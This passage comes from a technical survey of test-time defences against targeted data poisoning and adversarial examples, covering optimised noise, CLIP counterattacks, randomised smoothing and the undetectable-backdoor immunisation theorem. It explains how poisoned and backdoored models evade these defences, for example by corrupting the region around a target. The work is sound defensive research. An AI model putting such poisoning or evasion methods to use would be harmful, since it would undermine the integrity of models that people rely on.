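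The third point rules out more sophisticated versions of the same idea. It has the same poisoned score as the target, and because the classifier is linear, any given shift changes both scores by the same amount. A defender who probed the poisoned classifier around the two points would see identical results, whatever noise they used and however many queries they made. But one point belongs to A and the other to B, so no rule based only on how the poisoned scores respond to noise can classify both correctly.

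Real networks are not linear, so the surroundings of a poisoned target may differ from those of a clean image in a way that a defender could recognise, but this would have to be shown for actual attacks. The model's confidence is a poor guide. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, tried to find the targets of several attacks by ranking test inputs by how certain the model was. In one attack on a model that judges the sentiment of film reviews, the four targeted positive reviews ranked roughly 65th to 100th from the most certain prediction, and roughly 13th to 50th from the least certain. In some attacks on images and speech, high certainty was a fairly useful clue. A defender who does not know the attack therefore cannot tell whether to look for high or low certainty.

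Errors like the one in the example can easily outweigh the benefit. Wu and colleagues counted the wrong predictions their noise corrected and the correct ones it spoiled. They found that the number spoiled depends mainly on the strength of the defender's noise and hardly at all on the strength of the attacker's. Every image in their tests was under attack, so there were many predictions to correct, whereas a targeted poisoning attack leaves only one.

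### Evidence from outside the prediction

The defender needs evidence about the true label that does not come from the poisoned model's prediction. Most published defences against adversarial examples have such a source. Seven of the nine that Croce and colleagues tested, for example, use an additional network. But in the case of poisoning, a defender who has any such source may no longer need the poisoned model or the noise.

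A defender who has a second, clean model doesn't need the noise defence, because they can use that model instead of the poisoned one. Xu and colleagues assume that the defender has the clean training set and can train such a model on it in one ordinary training run. The noise defence they suggest therefore makes little sense under their own assumptions.

The second model might be trustworthy but weak, for instance because its owner trained it on a small set of carefully checked images. If the poisoned model is right on 95% of inputs and the trusted one on 80%, they must disagree on at least 15% of inputs, or 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. At most a handful of those disagreements involve a target. Taking the trusted model's label whenever they disagree is the same as using the trusted model for every input, so accuracy drops to 80%.

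The defender might use noise to check the trusted label, accepting it only if a small perturbation makes the poisoned model agree with it. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the trusted model's score is x1 − 1.2. It classifies all three points in the table correctly, and the rule corrects the target's label while keeping the other two correct. But the trusted model misclassifies (1.1, −0.6), which belongs to A. The poisoned model classifies that point correctly, but a shift of only 0.141 makes it agree with the wrong label. The combined rule is better than blindly pushing inputs away, and how much better depends on where the trusted model makes mistakes.

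Xu and colleagues also suggest comparing several models, or asking a person to look, for the inputs that are easiest to poison. Comparing models helps only if they weren't trained on the same poisoned data, since some attacks work on many architectures. A person can easily label the target because it is an ordinary picture, and then no model is needed for that picture. People can't check every input, so a ranking by vulnerability would be valuable.

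Even if a defender has too few trusted, labelled examples to train a weak model, they can still use them to measure how much noise ordinary inputs tolerate. The defender could increase ε until the model's predictions on, say, 1% of the trusted examples change from right to wrong. This limits the damage to clean inputs and leaves the poisoned model in use, but it doesn't reveal the correct label of any new input.

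Training examples that resemble the input are more informative. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, use similar examples to clean a training set. They find each training image's k nearest neighbours in feature space and discard the image if its label is not the most common among them. Poisons made by feature collision lie among images of the target's true class, so once k exceeds twice the number of poisons, the poisons' label cannot be the most common among their neighbours. With k = 5,000, the method removed 799 of 800 such poisons and 0.6% of the clean images.

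A defender could also label the target at test time by the same vote among its neighbours. Peri and colleagues did not try this. It would require features that the poison has not altered, and they obtained theirs from a network first trained on clean data. When Shafahi and colleagues let the victim retrain every layer, the target ended up among images of the wrong class, so a vote would give it the wrong label. With sound features and mostly correct labels, the vote would probably succeed, but it would then replace the model's final layer and again make the noise unnecessary.

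Checkpoints saved during training offer another kind of evidence. Hammoudeh and Lowd use them to estimate how strongly each training example influenced a given prediction. At several checkpoints, they compute the gradient for the training example and the gradient for the test input with its predicted label, and they add up the cosines of the angles between the two. An ordinary prediction depends on many examples that each contribute a little, while a poisoned one depends on an unusual number of very influential examples, because a small set of poisons has to overcome all the clean data. In their tests on the Convex Polytope attack, with 50 poisons among 25,000 training images, the target ranked first about three times out of four. They did not test gradient matching, but that attack works by aligning the same gradients that the method compares, so the method should detect it too.

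This method needs no clean data, but it needs the training set and the saved stages. It identifies the target and the likely poisons, but not the correct label. Hammoudeh and Lowd then delete the most influential examples and retrain, repeating this until the prediction changes. In the Convex Polytope tests, this removed at most 0.03% of the clean data and left accuracy unchanged. They also mention a simpler remedy, in which a person examines the target and its correct label is stored in a lookup table. The defender can then keep using the poisoned model without adding noise.

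Some defences use a generative model to make the input more realistic before classifying it. Croce and colleagues describe one that adds random noise to the image, moves it in ten steps towards something more realistic, and averages the classifier's predictions over ten repetitions. This makes sense against adversarial noise, which makes an image less realistic, but the poisoned target is already a realistic picture of an aeroplane. A good generative model will return a slightly different picture of the same aeroplane, and the poisoned classifier may well label it a bird again. If the label does change, it changes because of incidental differences between the two pictures, much as it would with random noise. If the generative model can estimate how probable an image is for each class separately, the defender can choose the class that makes the image most probable. The generative model then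 serves as the classifier, and the defender no longer needs the poisoned one.

A defender with enough evidence to identify the true label therefore tends not to need the poisoned model, while weaker evidence doesn't establish which way to perturb the input. Optimised noise is most plausibly useful between these cases, when the defender has good reason to suspect a particular input but does not know its true label and cannot retrain soon. Perturbing inputs away from their predicted labels would then affect only the suspected ones. With two classes, this is unnecessary because a defender who distrusts one label can just give the other. With more classes, the result depends on which class the perturbation moves the input towards.

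### When the runner-up is the true class

If a model with ten classes labels an image "bird" and the defender rejects that answer, nine labels remain. The natural choice is the runner-up, but the term is ambiguous. It can mean the class with the second-highest score or the class that the input reaches first when it moves. For a linear classifier with scores z and weight vectors w, the distance to class c, if no third class intervenes, is

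(z_ŷ − z_c) / ‖w_ŷ − w_c‖

Suppose "bird" leads "plane" by 0.5 points and "ship" by 1, and the denominators are 1 for "plane" and 4 for "ship". Dividing each lead by its denominator gives a distance of 0.5 to "plane" and 0.25 to "ship". The smallest noise that changes the label therefore changes it to "ship", even though "plane" has the second-highest score. If the image shows a plane, the defender would have done better to pick the class with the second-highest score and add no noise.

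Whether the second-highest score belongs to the true class depends on how the poison changed the scores. A simplified calculation gives some reason to expect that it does. The calculation assumes that the clean model ranked the true class first, that only the final layer changes, and that the poison acts exactly like training on the target with label y_p in very small steps. Each step raises the score of y_p and lowers every other score in proportion to that class's current probability. The true class's score falls fastest because that class is the most probable. But as it approaches the score of a third class, the two fall at nearly the same rate, so it never drops below. The true class is therefore still second when y_p overtakes it.

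Actual training departs from these assumptions because the steps are larger, clean examples also update the same weights, and the feature extractor may change too. In the calculation, the true class also loses most of its lead over the others, so a small disturbance could rank it below them.

Xu and colleagues' transfer-learning experiments, in which only the final layer was trained, come closest to this setting. Among images that clean models classified correctly at the end of training but least consistently during it (those with low EPA), Bullseye Polytope succeeded 94.7% of the time. Average confidence in the true label fell by 0.750, and confidence in the poison class rose by 0.661. The other eight classes together gained only about 0.09, so the attack mostly moved confidence from the true class to the poison class. This fits the calculation, but Xu and colleagues do not report which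 class came second, and the averages do not show this for individual images. Anyone with the poisoned models could easily check.

The rule is least reliable for images that are hard for clean models to classify. If a clean model gives three classes similar scores, the true class may have ranked second or third even before the attack. In CIFAR-10, attacks succeed most often on these images. *Adaptive Modeling Against Adversarial Attacks* notes a similar limit: its own method may fail where more than two classes meet.

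Researchers studying adversarial examples have looked for better ways to choose among many classes. *Advancing Adversarial Robustness Through Adversarial Logit Update* (2023) compares the class scores of an attacked image with those of a cleaned version and picks the class whose score rises most after cleaning. The target of a poisoning attack has no cleaner version to compare against. The nearest equivalent would be to compare the scores that a poisoned model and a clean model give the same image, which requires having the clean model.

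*Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* (2019) observes that attacks leave a recognisable pattern across all the scores, from which a program can learn to recover the original label. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) likewise uses adversarial examples to train a small additional classifier for each predicted class, and acknowledges that protecting one classifier with another "might seem tautological". Adversarial examples take little computation to make in large numbers, but each example of successful poisoning requires an attack and a newly trained model. Xu and colleagues report up to 1 hour and 40 minutes for gradient matching on CIFAR-10, so a thousand examples could take some 1,700 hours on one graphics processor. The pattern learned from them might also not hold for a different attack.

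## What happened when optimised noise was used against adversarial examples

Since at least 2018, researchers have optimised test inputs to counter adversarial examples. These defences often scored well when they first appeared, but most of the gains shrank or vanished under *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

The usual measure is *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Researchers state the attacker's limit as a fraction of the 0 to 255 range of colour values, so a limit of 8/255 means that no value may change by more than 8. Most of the tests use two attacks, PGD and AutoAttack. PGD (projected gradient descent) is the standard step-by-step search for adversarial noise. AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail.

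### Four ways to repair an image

Alfarra and colleagues' anti-adversary method adds noise that strengthens the model's current prediction, which is meant to hinder attackers searching for noise that changes it. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the method makes a simple attack that only queries the model need more queries. On CIFAR-10, it raised an ordinary network's accuracy under one query-based attack from 4.8% to 72.7%. It raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 60.53% to 79.21%.

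The last figure overstates the protection because the method doesn't correct existing errors. AutoAttack's adversarial images had already reduced the original network's accuracy to 60.53%, so an attacker could get the same result by using those images and ignoring the defence. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge this but consider an attacker with that much knowledge the least realistic case.

Wu and colleagues noticed that small changes can undo many adversarial examples. On one adversarially trained network, adding random noise to the attacked images cut the success rate of the DeepFool attack from 41.85% to 34.52%. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that causes an error, so its images end up just past the decision boundary, where a small shift can bring them back. PGD, another attack, keeps raising the loss after the predicted label has changed, and random noise generally reduced its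 success rate by less than 4 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues' *hedge defence* replaces the random noise with noise optimised over 20 steps to raise the loss for every class at once. Against AutoAttack, it raised the robust accuracy of their best adversarially trained network from 66.16% to 72.66%. On a network trained without adversarial examples, it gave no improvement over random noise. Robust accuracy against PGD was zero with either kind of noise. Against another attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, it was 84.29% with hedge defence and 84.37% with random noise.

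Mao and colleagues' defence adds noise to the input, optimised over 40 steps to lower the contrastive loss that adversarial noise has raised. The limit on this added noise is twice the attacker's. One network's robust accuracy rose from 60.22% to 67.79% against AutoAttack and from 62.30% to 64.64% against PGD. They also simulated an attacker who knows about the defence and tries to keep the contrastive loss low. Doing so weakened the attack on the classifier so much that, in their view, the attacker does best to ignore the defence.

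Purification with a generative model adds enough random noise to drown out the attacker's, then restores a natural-looking image, which the classifier should classify correctly.

### The 2022 re-evaluation

Croce and colleagues retested nine defences, seven of which change the input. The original tests had relied heavily on *transfer attacks*, in which researchers make adversarial images for the undefended model and then try them on the defended one. Croce and colleagues instead assumed an attacker who knows the whole defence. This attacker must work out how each pixel affects the final prediction, which is difficult when the defence runs dozens of optimisation steps in between.

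The main attack ran the defence, computed the gradient at the purified image, and applied it to the original pixels as if the defence had changed nothing. If the defence used random numbers, the attack averaged the gradient over several runs. For hedge defence, the adversarial images were made against a shortened version with 5 steps instead of 20, averaged over four runs, and were then tested on the full version. For a defence that makes the predictions for two altered versions of an image agree, the attack averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images. This reduced that defence's robust accuracy from the reported 51.02% to 3.7%.

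The anti-adversary method failed against a much weaker attacker. Croce and colleagues tested it with an attack that had access only to the predicted label and could make up to 10,000 queries. The network scored 66.6% both with and without the defence.

They also found a problem with how researchers had used AutoAttack. If AutoAttack fails to find an adversarial image, it returns the original by default, so in a transfer test against a fairly robust network, most of the supposedly attacked images are clean. This explains why Mao and colleagues' defence scored higher against AutoAttack than against PGD, although AutoAttack is the stronger attack.

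The table gives results for the seven defences that change the input, all on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. The reported scores are the ones Croce and colleagues list, so the score for hedge defence differs from the AutoAttack result above.

| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | Accuracy in the re-evaluation | Same network without the defence | Computing time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
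| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| Hedge defence | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46 times |
| Reversal with a contrastive loss | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407 times |
| Noise that makes a detector classify the image as clean | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40 times |
| Agreement between altered versions | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |
| One step on a learned objective | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4 times |
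| Purification with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |

None of these defences improved a network that was already robust, and three made it slightly worse. The adaptive attack left the defended network scoring a point below the undefended one, so Mao and colleagues were wrong to argue that an informed attacker gains nothing. That test used smaller image batches than the original, which may have weakened the defence, but transfer attacks in the same set-up closely reproduced the published scores.

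Purification is the exception. It raised a network's robustness from zero to 33.7%, though this is still far below what adversarial training achieves.

### Diffusion purification since then

Later work on purification has mostly used diffusion models, which learn to generate images by gradually removing noise. DiffPure, published in 2022, adds a moderate amount of noise to the input and then removes it in dozens of steps. Its developers tested it against adaptive attacks, but they approximated the gradient because computing it exactly through every step took too much memory.

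*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questions this approximation because its quality depends on the numerical solver, and notes that nobody had compared different attacks using the full gradient. One later attack replaced the purification process with a simpler one. Another recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them, which made the full gradient feasible to compute but took more time. According to *ADBM* (2024), even these evaluations were insufficient, so the early scores probably overstate how robust diffusion purification is.

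*ADBM* also reports that raising the number of noising steps from 100 to 150 increased robust accuracy at 8/255 from 42.16% to 49.02% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.38% to 87.89%. Adding more noise removes more of the attacker's changes along with more of the original image.

### Counterattacks for CLIP

Since 2025, much of the research on optimising test inputs has moved to CLIP, the image-text model that Carlini and Terzis poisoned. Ordinary CLIP models have almost no robustness, and adversarial training takes a lot of computation and makes them worse at recognising clean images. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) proposed test-time counterattacks, which need neither training nor a second network.

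The method first adds random noise and measures how far this moves the image's *embedding*, the list of numbers that CLIP computes for it. Xing and colleagues found that weak noise moves the embeddings of PGD-attacked images unusually little, which they call false stability. If the embedding moves by at least 20% of its length, the method leaves the random noise as it is. Otherwise it optimises the noise to push the embedding as far as possible from where it was. The defender doesn't need a label, only the assumption that the attacker put the embedding in the wrong place.

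Wu and colleagues, like Xing and colleagues, found that PGD images resist random noise. Their finding that adversarial examples are fragile seems to contradict false stability, but their most fragile examples came from attacks that stay close to the decision boundary. In Xing and colleagues' tests, random noise four times as strong as the attacker's perturbation raised average robust accuracy only from 2.70% to 3.86%, while optimised noise of the same strength raised it to 39.17%.

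These results come from 16 datasets attacked with 10 steps of PGD at 1/255. At 4/255, counterattacks reached 20.63%, while the anti-adversary method and hedge defence scored about 1% or less. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same three methods on the same datasets in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* and got quite different results. The last column of the table covers only the six general-purpose datasets.

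| Defence | Xing and colleagues, PGD at 1/255 | Nie and colleagues, PGD at 1/255 | Xing and colleagues, PGD at 4/255 | Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Anti-adversary | 12.0% | 34.4% | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| Hedge defence | 13.8% | 11.0% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Test-time counterattacks | 39.2% | 24.5% | 20.6% | 0.6% |

At 1/255, the two groups disagree even about which method is best. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) likewise reports 78.5% for the anti-adversary method on CIFAR-10 and 18.4% for counterattacks, whereas Xing and colleagues found 12.39% and 28.75%. The anti-adversary method's high scores are odd because it is designed to keep the model's prediction, so it should not correct a label that has already changed. Xing and colleagues' version makes the image more similar to the best-matching caption but ignores the other captions,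 so another caption may become the best match. Such details, and differences between versions of CLIP, probably affect these comparisons more than the principles behind the defences do.

In *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness* (CVPR 2026 Findings), Brahma and Biswas also conclude that the two older methods give CLIP little robustness. In their supplement, they report scores over 15 datasets of 0.56% for the anti-adversary method and 1.27% for hedge defence, under 10 steps of PGD at 4/255. However, their scores are identical to Xing and colleagues' on the datasets that both papers cover, so this is not an independent confirmation. Nie and colleagues' results under AutoAttack are better evidence.

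Brahma and Biswas's defence compares how far an image's embedding moves under two levels of random noise. It corrects images that this comparison marks as suspicious, using the average embedding of ten noisy copies as a reference. The defence averaged 48.73% in the same test, compared with 21.45% for counterattacks, and took about as long per image.

On CIFAR-10, the defence reached 77.77% accuracy against PGD at 4/255 but only 46.31% against a longer PGD attack at 1/255. An attacker allowed noise of 4/255 can also use less, so the true robust accuracy at 4/255 is at most 46.31%, not 77.77%. Stronger noise is apparently easier to detect, so an attacker who knew about the defence would use weaker noise.

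Most of these tests do not involve an attacker who knows the defence. In their main experiments, Xing and colleagues assume that the attacker knows CLIP's weights but not what the user does to the image, though they formulate an attack on the complete defence in an appendix. *FPT-Noise* makes the same assumption, and Brahma and Biswas's supplement reports no attack adapted to their method.

Several later papers try to improve the direction of the counterattack. *ATAC* (2025) points out that an embedding can leave the wrong region without getting closer to the right meaning. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) searches in more varied directions and reports average robust accuracy 9.80 points above Xing and colleagues' method under 10-step PGD. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) uses several views of the image to guide the search.

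Nie and colleagues found that blurring away fine detail changes the embeddings of clean images gradually but those of adversarial images abruptly. Their defence compares an image's embeddings before and after blurring and leaves the image alone if they are similar enough. Otherwise, it optimises noise over three steps to move the image's embedding towards the blurred version's and away from where it started. The defence scored 66.4% in the AutoAttack test in the table's last column. It is also fast, because most clean images skip the optimisation. A clean image took 4.16 milliseconds, compared with 3.37 for CLIP alone, about 32 for the anti-adversary method and 184 for hedge defence.

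The result on SUN397, a collection of photographs of places, suggests that these attacks, too, targeted CLIP alone. The defended model classified 66.3% of attacked images correctly, compared with 63.0% of clean ones. An attack on the complete system should not raise its accuracy, since the attacker could do better by leaving the images unchanged.

A plausible explanation for why an attack can improve accuracy is that the attacker's noise contains information about the true label. The attacker computes the noise from that label to push the image away from it, so a defence that reverses the push moves the image towards the label, even if CLIP would have misclassified the clean image. When Nie and colleagues used an attack that ignores the label, their defence's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 60.3% to 49.7%, which fits this explanation. But counterattacks did better under the same change, so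 label information cannot fully explain the improvement.

### Which assumptions survive for a poisoned target

Most of these defences assume that the model classifies the original image correctly, which is false for a poisoned target. Purification could help only by changing the image enough to move it out of the mislabelled region. *ADBM*'s figures show that the extra noise this requires also makes the model worse on clean images.

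Mao and colleagues' theoretical argument does not apply either. They proved that their method raises an upper bound on accuracy if an attack has disrupted the image's natural structure and so hidden information about its class, but the structure of an unaltered aeroplane picture is intact. For the same reason, the picture would probably pass Nie and colleagues' check, unless the poison has made the model depend on fine details that blurring removes.

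A defender who reverses an attacker's noise may also benefit from the noise's direction, which the attacker calculated from the true label. In a poisoning attack, the target input contains no noise to reverse.

Hedge defence's results on ordinary networks are the most relevant to poisoning, because the standard poisoning experiments train ordinary networks. On these networks, optimised noise was no better than random noise, and both worked only on images that had barely crossed the decision boundary. A poisoned target may lie further past the boundary, because training does not stop as soon as the target's label changes. The very confident errors in Shafahi and colleagues' single-poison attacks also suggest that the target is more like a PGD image than a DeepFool image, although confidence is an imperfect guide to distance from the boundary.

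The assumption behind counterattacks is the most likely to hold under poisoning. They require only that the embedding is in the wrong place, and whether it is depends on the poisoning attack. If the feature extractor is frozen, the target's features are already correct, so there is little reason to move them. But when an attacker poisons CLIP itself, as Carlini and Terzis did, training pulls the photograph's embedding towards the false caption. Moving it away is then a reasonable first step, although *ATAC*'s objection still applies and the new position may be no better.

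The method would also have to flag the photograph as suspicious, which happens only if random noise barely changes its embedding. Training on several slightly noisy copies of a photograph might make its embedding that stable. No published experiment appears to test counterattacks on a poisoned CLIP model, although both the attack and the defence exist.

A poisoner cannot change the test image, which helps the defender. The attackers in Croce and colleagues' study adjusted the test image to the defence, so the poor scores under adaptive attacks do not carry over directly to poisoning. A poisoner can still prepare by optimising the poisons over perturbed versions of the target. This is fairly simple for random noise, but optimised noise is harder to anticipate because it depends on the finished model's weights, which the poisoner can only approximate.

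The loss of accuracy on clean images does carry over to poisoning, and it matters more when there is only one target to correct. Hedge defence lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.78% to 91.50%, or 328 more errors in 10,000 images. Counterattacks lowered CLIP's accuracy on clean ImageNet images from 59.69% to 49.39% with two steps of optimisation, and to 34.00% with the five steps that Xing and colleagues used against stronger attacks.

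## Averaging predictions over random noise

Optimised noise did no better than random noise on ordinary networks, so a defender might as well try random noise, which is simpler. A single random draw can move an image towards the right label or further away from it. *Randomised smoothing* makes the result depend less on any one draw by classifying many noisy copies of the input and taking a vote or an average. Its mathematical guarantees concern inputs that an attacker has altered, but a poisoning attack leaves the target input unchanged.

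### How the vote works

The defender chooses a noise strength σ. For each noisy copy, the defender draws a random number for every colour value from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, adds these numbers to the image, and asks the model for a label. The most frequent label is the final answer. With unlimited copies, the smoothed model g would be

g(x) = the label c for which P[f(x + ε) = c] is largest, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

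where f is the original model. Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, describe the two extremes. At σ = 0 the vote changes nothing, and as σ grows without limit, g gives every input the same label.

In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that the vote is stable. If the winning label has a probability p above one half, g gives that same label to every input within a distance

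R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and distance is the square root of the summed squared changes to the colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.25, a label that wins 99% of the vote has a *certified radius* R of 0.58, and one that wins 60% has a radius of 0.06. Estimating p reliably takes many queries. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, used 100,000 noisy copies per image.

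The theorem certifies the winning label whether or not it is correct. If the model classifies 99% of the noisy copies of a poisoned aeroplane image as "bird", the theorem certifies "bird" for that image and for every image within 0.58 of it.

### Why the shape of the mislabelled region matters

The distance ρ, the smallest change that frees the target from the attacker's label, does not alone determine whether a vote over noisy copies will correct that label. Suppose two poisoned models both have ρ = 1. In the first, the wrong label covers only a ball of radius 1 around the target. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so Gaussian noise typically has a length of σ√3072, or about 55σ. At σ = 0.02, which is about 5 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, the length is about 1.1. Nearly every noisy copy therefore lands outside the ball, and the vote gives the target the most common label just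 outside it.

In the other model, every point on the target's side of a flat boundary gets the wrong label. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move a copy across it, and that part's typical size is σ, not 55σ. At σ = 0.02, almost no copies cross. Stronger noise does not change the majority vote either, because it points away from the boundary as often as towards it, so fewer than half of the copies cross. Mehra and colleagues note that smoothing a linear classifier leaves its decisions unchanged. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the target lies 0.354 from the boundary. With σ = 0.354, 16% of the target's noisy copies would get the correct label A and 84% would get the attacker's label B.

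Optimisation can direct the noise towards the boundary, so optimised noise needs a length of just over 1 in both models. Random noise therefore works well against islands but poorly against shifted boundaries. Real networks have curved boundaries that fit neither model exactly, and nobody appears to have measured which model is closer for the standard targeted attacks.

The noise also has to be weak enough for the model to recognise what is in the picture. Mehra and colleagues report that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average certified radius close to zero on images of ships, compared with about 0.5 for the same network trained on noisy images with σ = 0.25. Misclassified images count as zero in this average. A defender who receives a finished model that was trained without noise can probably use only much weaker noise.

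### The immunisation theorem

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved a guarantee that requires no assumptions about the model. They needed one because they had shown that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. Their defence, which they call evaluation-time immunisation, replaces the model h with its average over Gaussian noise:

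h̃(x) = the average of h(x + t), with t drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The model here outputs a number between −1 and 1 rather than a label. For a two-class problem, the sign of the number can serve as the label. The theorem compares h̃ with the true function f*, which gives the ideal output for every input, and makes two promises:

smoothness: |h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − y‖

accuracy: error(h̃) ≤ error(h) + 2Lσ√d

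The error is the average absolute difference from f* over all inputs, and d is the number of values in an input. The smoothness guarantee holds for any h with outputs in the permitted range, even one built maliciously. The accuracy guarantee also requires that the inputs be spread uniformly over a region of finite volume and that the true function be *L-Lipschitz*, meaning that its output changes by at most L times the distance between two inputs.

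h̃ is smooth because h̃(x) and h̃(y) are averages of the same function h, weighted by bell-shaped curves centred at x and y. Since h never exceeds 1 in size, the two averages can differ by no more than the area between the curves, which is small when x and y are close together relative to σ. The accuracy guarantee holds because the true function changes little over the distance that the noise typically covers. If h is accurate near x, the outputs being averaged are therefore nearly right for x. Averaging spreads any errors in h across nearby inputs but does not increase them on average.

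With d = 10,000, L = 0.001, a starting error of 0.05 and σ = 0.5, the noise adds at most 2 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.1, so the error bound rises from 0.05 to 0.15. The smoothness constant e√2/σ is about 7.7, so the theorem guarantees that two outputs stay within 0.25 of each other only if the inputs are at most about 0.033 apart. The noise has a typical length of 50. These values follow a recipe from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, in which L is d^(−3/4), σ is the starting error times d^(1/4), and the final error is at most three times the starting error.

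The published smoothness constant, e√2 (about 3.84), is larger than necessary. An exact calculation of the area between the curves gives √(2/π), or about 0.80, so the published inequality is true even though one line of its proof drops a cross term. In the example, the smaller constant extends the guaranteed distance from 0.033 to about 0.16. Even within that distance, the label is guaranteed not to change only if the output is more than 0.25 away from zero, because two outputs within 0.25 of each other can have opposite signs.

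The assumptions on the true function f* are hard to meet for images. The proof sets h and f* to zero outside the region that contains the inputs, so f* must change slowly across the region's edge. If the region consists of all images with colour values between 0 and 1, changing a single value by a little over 0.5 is enough to move any image outside it. With L = 0.001, f* could then never exceed about 0.0005 in size, which is too small to tell two classes apart. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues present the theorem as one example of what such a proof can show and suggest variants with other kinds of noise and distance. They also point out that a user can measure the smoothed model's accuracy directly, since its smoothness does not depend on these assumptions.

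The average is fairly practical to compute. By the paper's formula, about 74,000 queries bring the estimate within 0.01 of the true average with 95% probability, regardless of image size. About 740 queries bring it within 0.1 with the same probability.

### Why the theorem leaves a poisoned target exposed

The smoothness guarantee helps against backdoors because their triggers change the input. If the smoothed model is correct on the original input and the trigger is small compared with σ, adding the trigger cannot change its output much. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows σ can use a larger perturbation.

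When the target x_t is unaltered, there is no second input to compare it with, and using x_t as both inputs reduces the inequality to 0 ≤ 0. The inequality does require the target's smoothed output to be similar to those of its neighbours, so if the neighbours' outputs are known to be correct, the target's must be nearly correct too. But the inequality also holds when the outputs for the target and its neighbours are all wrong.

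The accuracy guarantee applies to the average error over all inputs. With true outputs of −1 and 1, a completely wrong answer has an error of 2, so one such answer among 10,000 test images raises the average error by 0.0002. The bound of 0.15 in the example would allow completely wrong answers on 7.5% of inputs, and the theorem doesn't rule out the attacker's target being one of them.

### Corrupting the whole neighbourhood

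*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explicitly raises this gap as an objection. Randomised smoothing works if the model correctly classifies most points near the input. An attacker who has chosen a target x* can make the model misclassify every point near x*. The model then gives every noisy copy of x* the attacker's label, so that label wins the vote, and the model's overall accuracy does not drop noticeably.

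A diagram from the original work on smoothing illustrates this. Coloured regions around an input show which label the model gives at each point, and circles show the spread of the noise. Blue marks the honest label. Smoothing gives the right answer in the diagram because blue covers most of the area under the noise, but a malicious trainer can change the labels the model gives in that area.

A test set is unlikely to expose the change, because it contains ordinary pictures and hardly ever a noisy copy of the targeted aeroplane. The defender could add noise to the test images and measure accuracy again, but this would show how the model behaves near those images, not near the target. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid the problem by querying the model at points far from the input, where an attacker with a single target has no reason to interfere.

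The objection is strongest when the attacker controls the whole training process. A data poisoner has to get the same result through a small share of the training examples. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues say that poisoned data is enough to defeat smoothing, citing *Universal Backdoor Attacks* by Schneider and colleagues, but that paper contains no test of smoothing. Schneider and colleagues tested four defences that repair the model, such as retraining it briefly on trusted data. They assert without testing that defences against adversarial examples fail against backdoors, reasoning that triggers are not adversarial perturbations.

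Carlini and Terzis's attack with noisy copies is better evidence that poisoned data can corrupt a neighbourhood, but it relied on false captions. Clean-label poisons usually do not resemble the target, so it is less clear how much of the neighbourhood around it they corrupt. Alam and Saalmann write that backdoors typically cause sharp local jumps in a model's output, which smoothing can remove, but also that an attacker can get around smoothing by corrupting a ball around the target. A worst-case proof cannot show which description fits the standard targeted attacks.

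### Poisoning a smoothed classifier

Mehra and colleagues designed a poisoning attack against models that use smoothing. The attacker adds faint noise to the training images of one class, keeps the labels correct, and tries to shrink that class's average certified radius on clean test images. The attack uses the two-level formulation of poisoning, where the inner problem is the victim's noisy training and the outer problem is reducing the certified radius.

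The victim models were trained on noisy images, and Mehra and colleagues certified them with noise of the same strength. The table gives their results for ships in CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed model classifies correctly with a certified radius above zero.

| Training method | Radius, clean data | Radius, poisoned data | Certified accuracy, clean data | Certified accuracy, poisoned data |
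|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.521 | 0.059 | 85.8% | 26.8% |
| Noise and a reward for larger radii | 0.593 | 0.379 | 83.8% | 72.4% |
| Noise and adversarial examples | 0.504 | 0.271 | 78.8% | 55.8% |

For the training method that rewards larger radii, the attackers prepared the poison with 2 noisy copies per image. The radius still fell by more than a third when the victim trained with 16. Poison made for one training method also worked against the others and against deeper networks.

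The attack seems to shift decision boundaries rather than create isolated regions of misclassification. Mehra and colleagues measured how far they had to move clean test images of ships to fool the smoothed model trained with Gaussian noise. Poisoning reduced the average distance from 1.754 to 0.132. In a simplified one-dimensional case, they proved that the attacker's best strategy is to shift all the poisoned points as far as allowed in one direction, which moves the decision boundary. Averaging at test time has little effect on such a shift.

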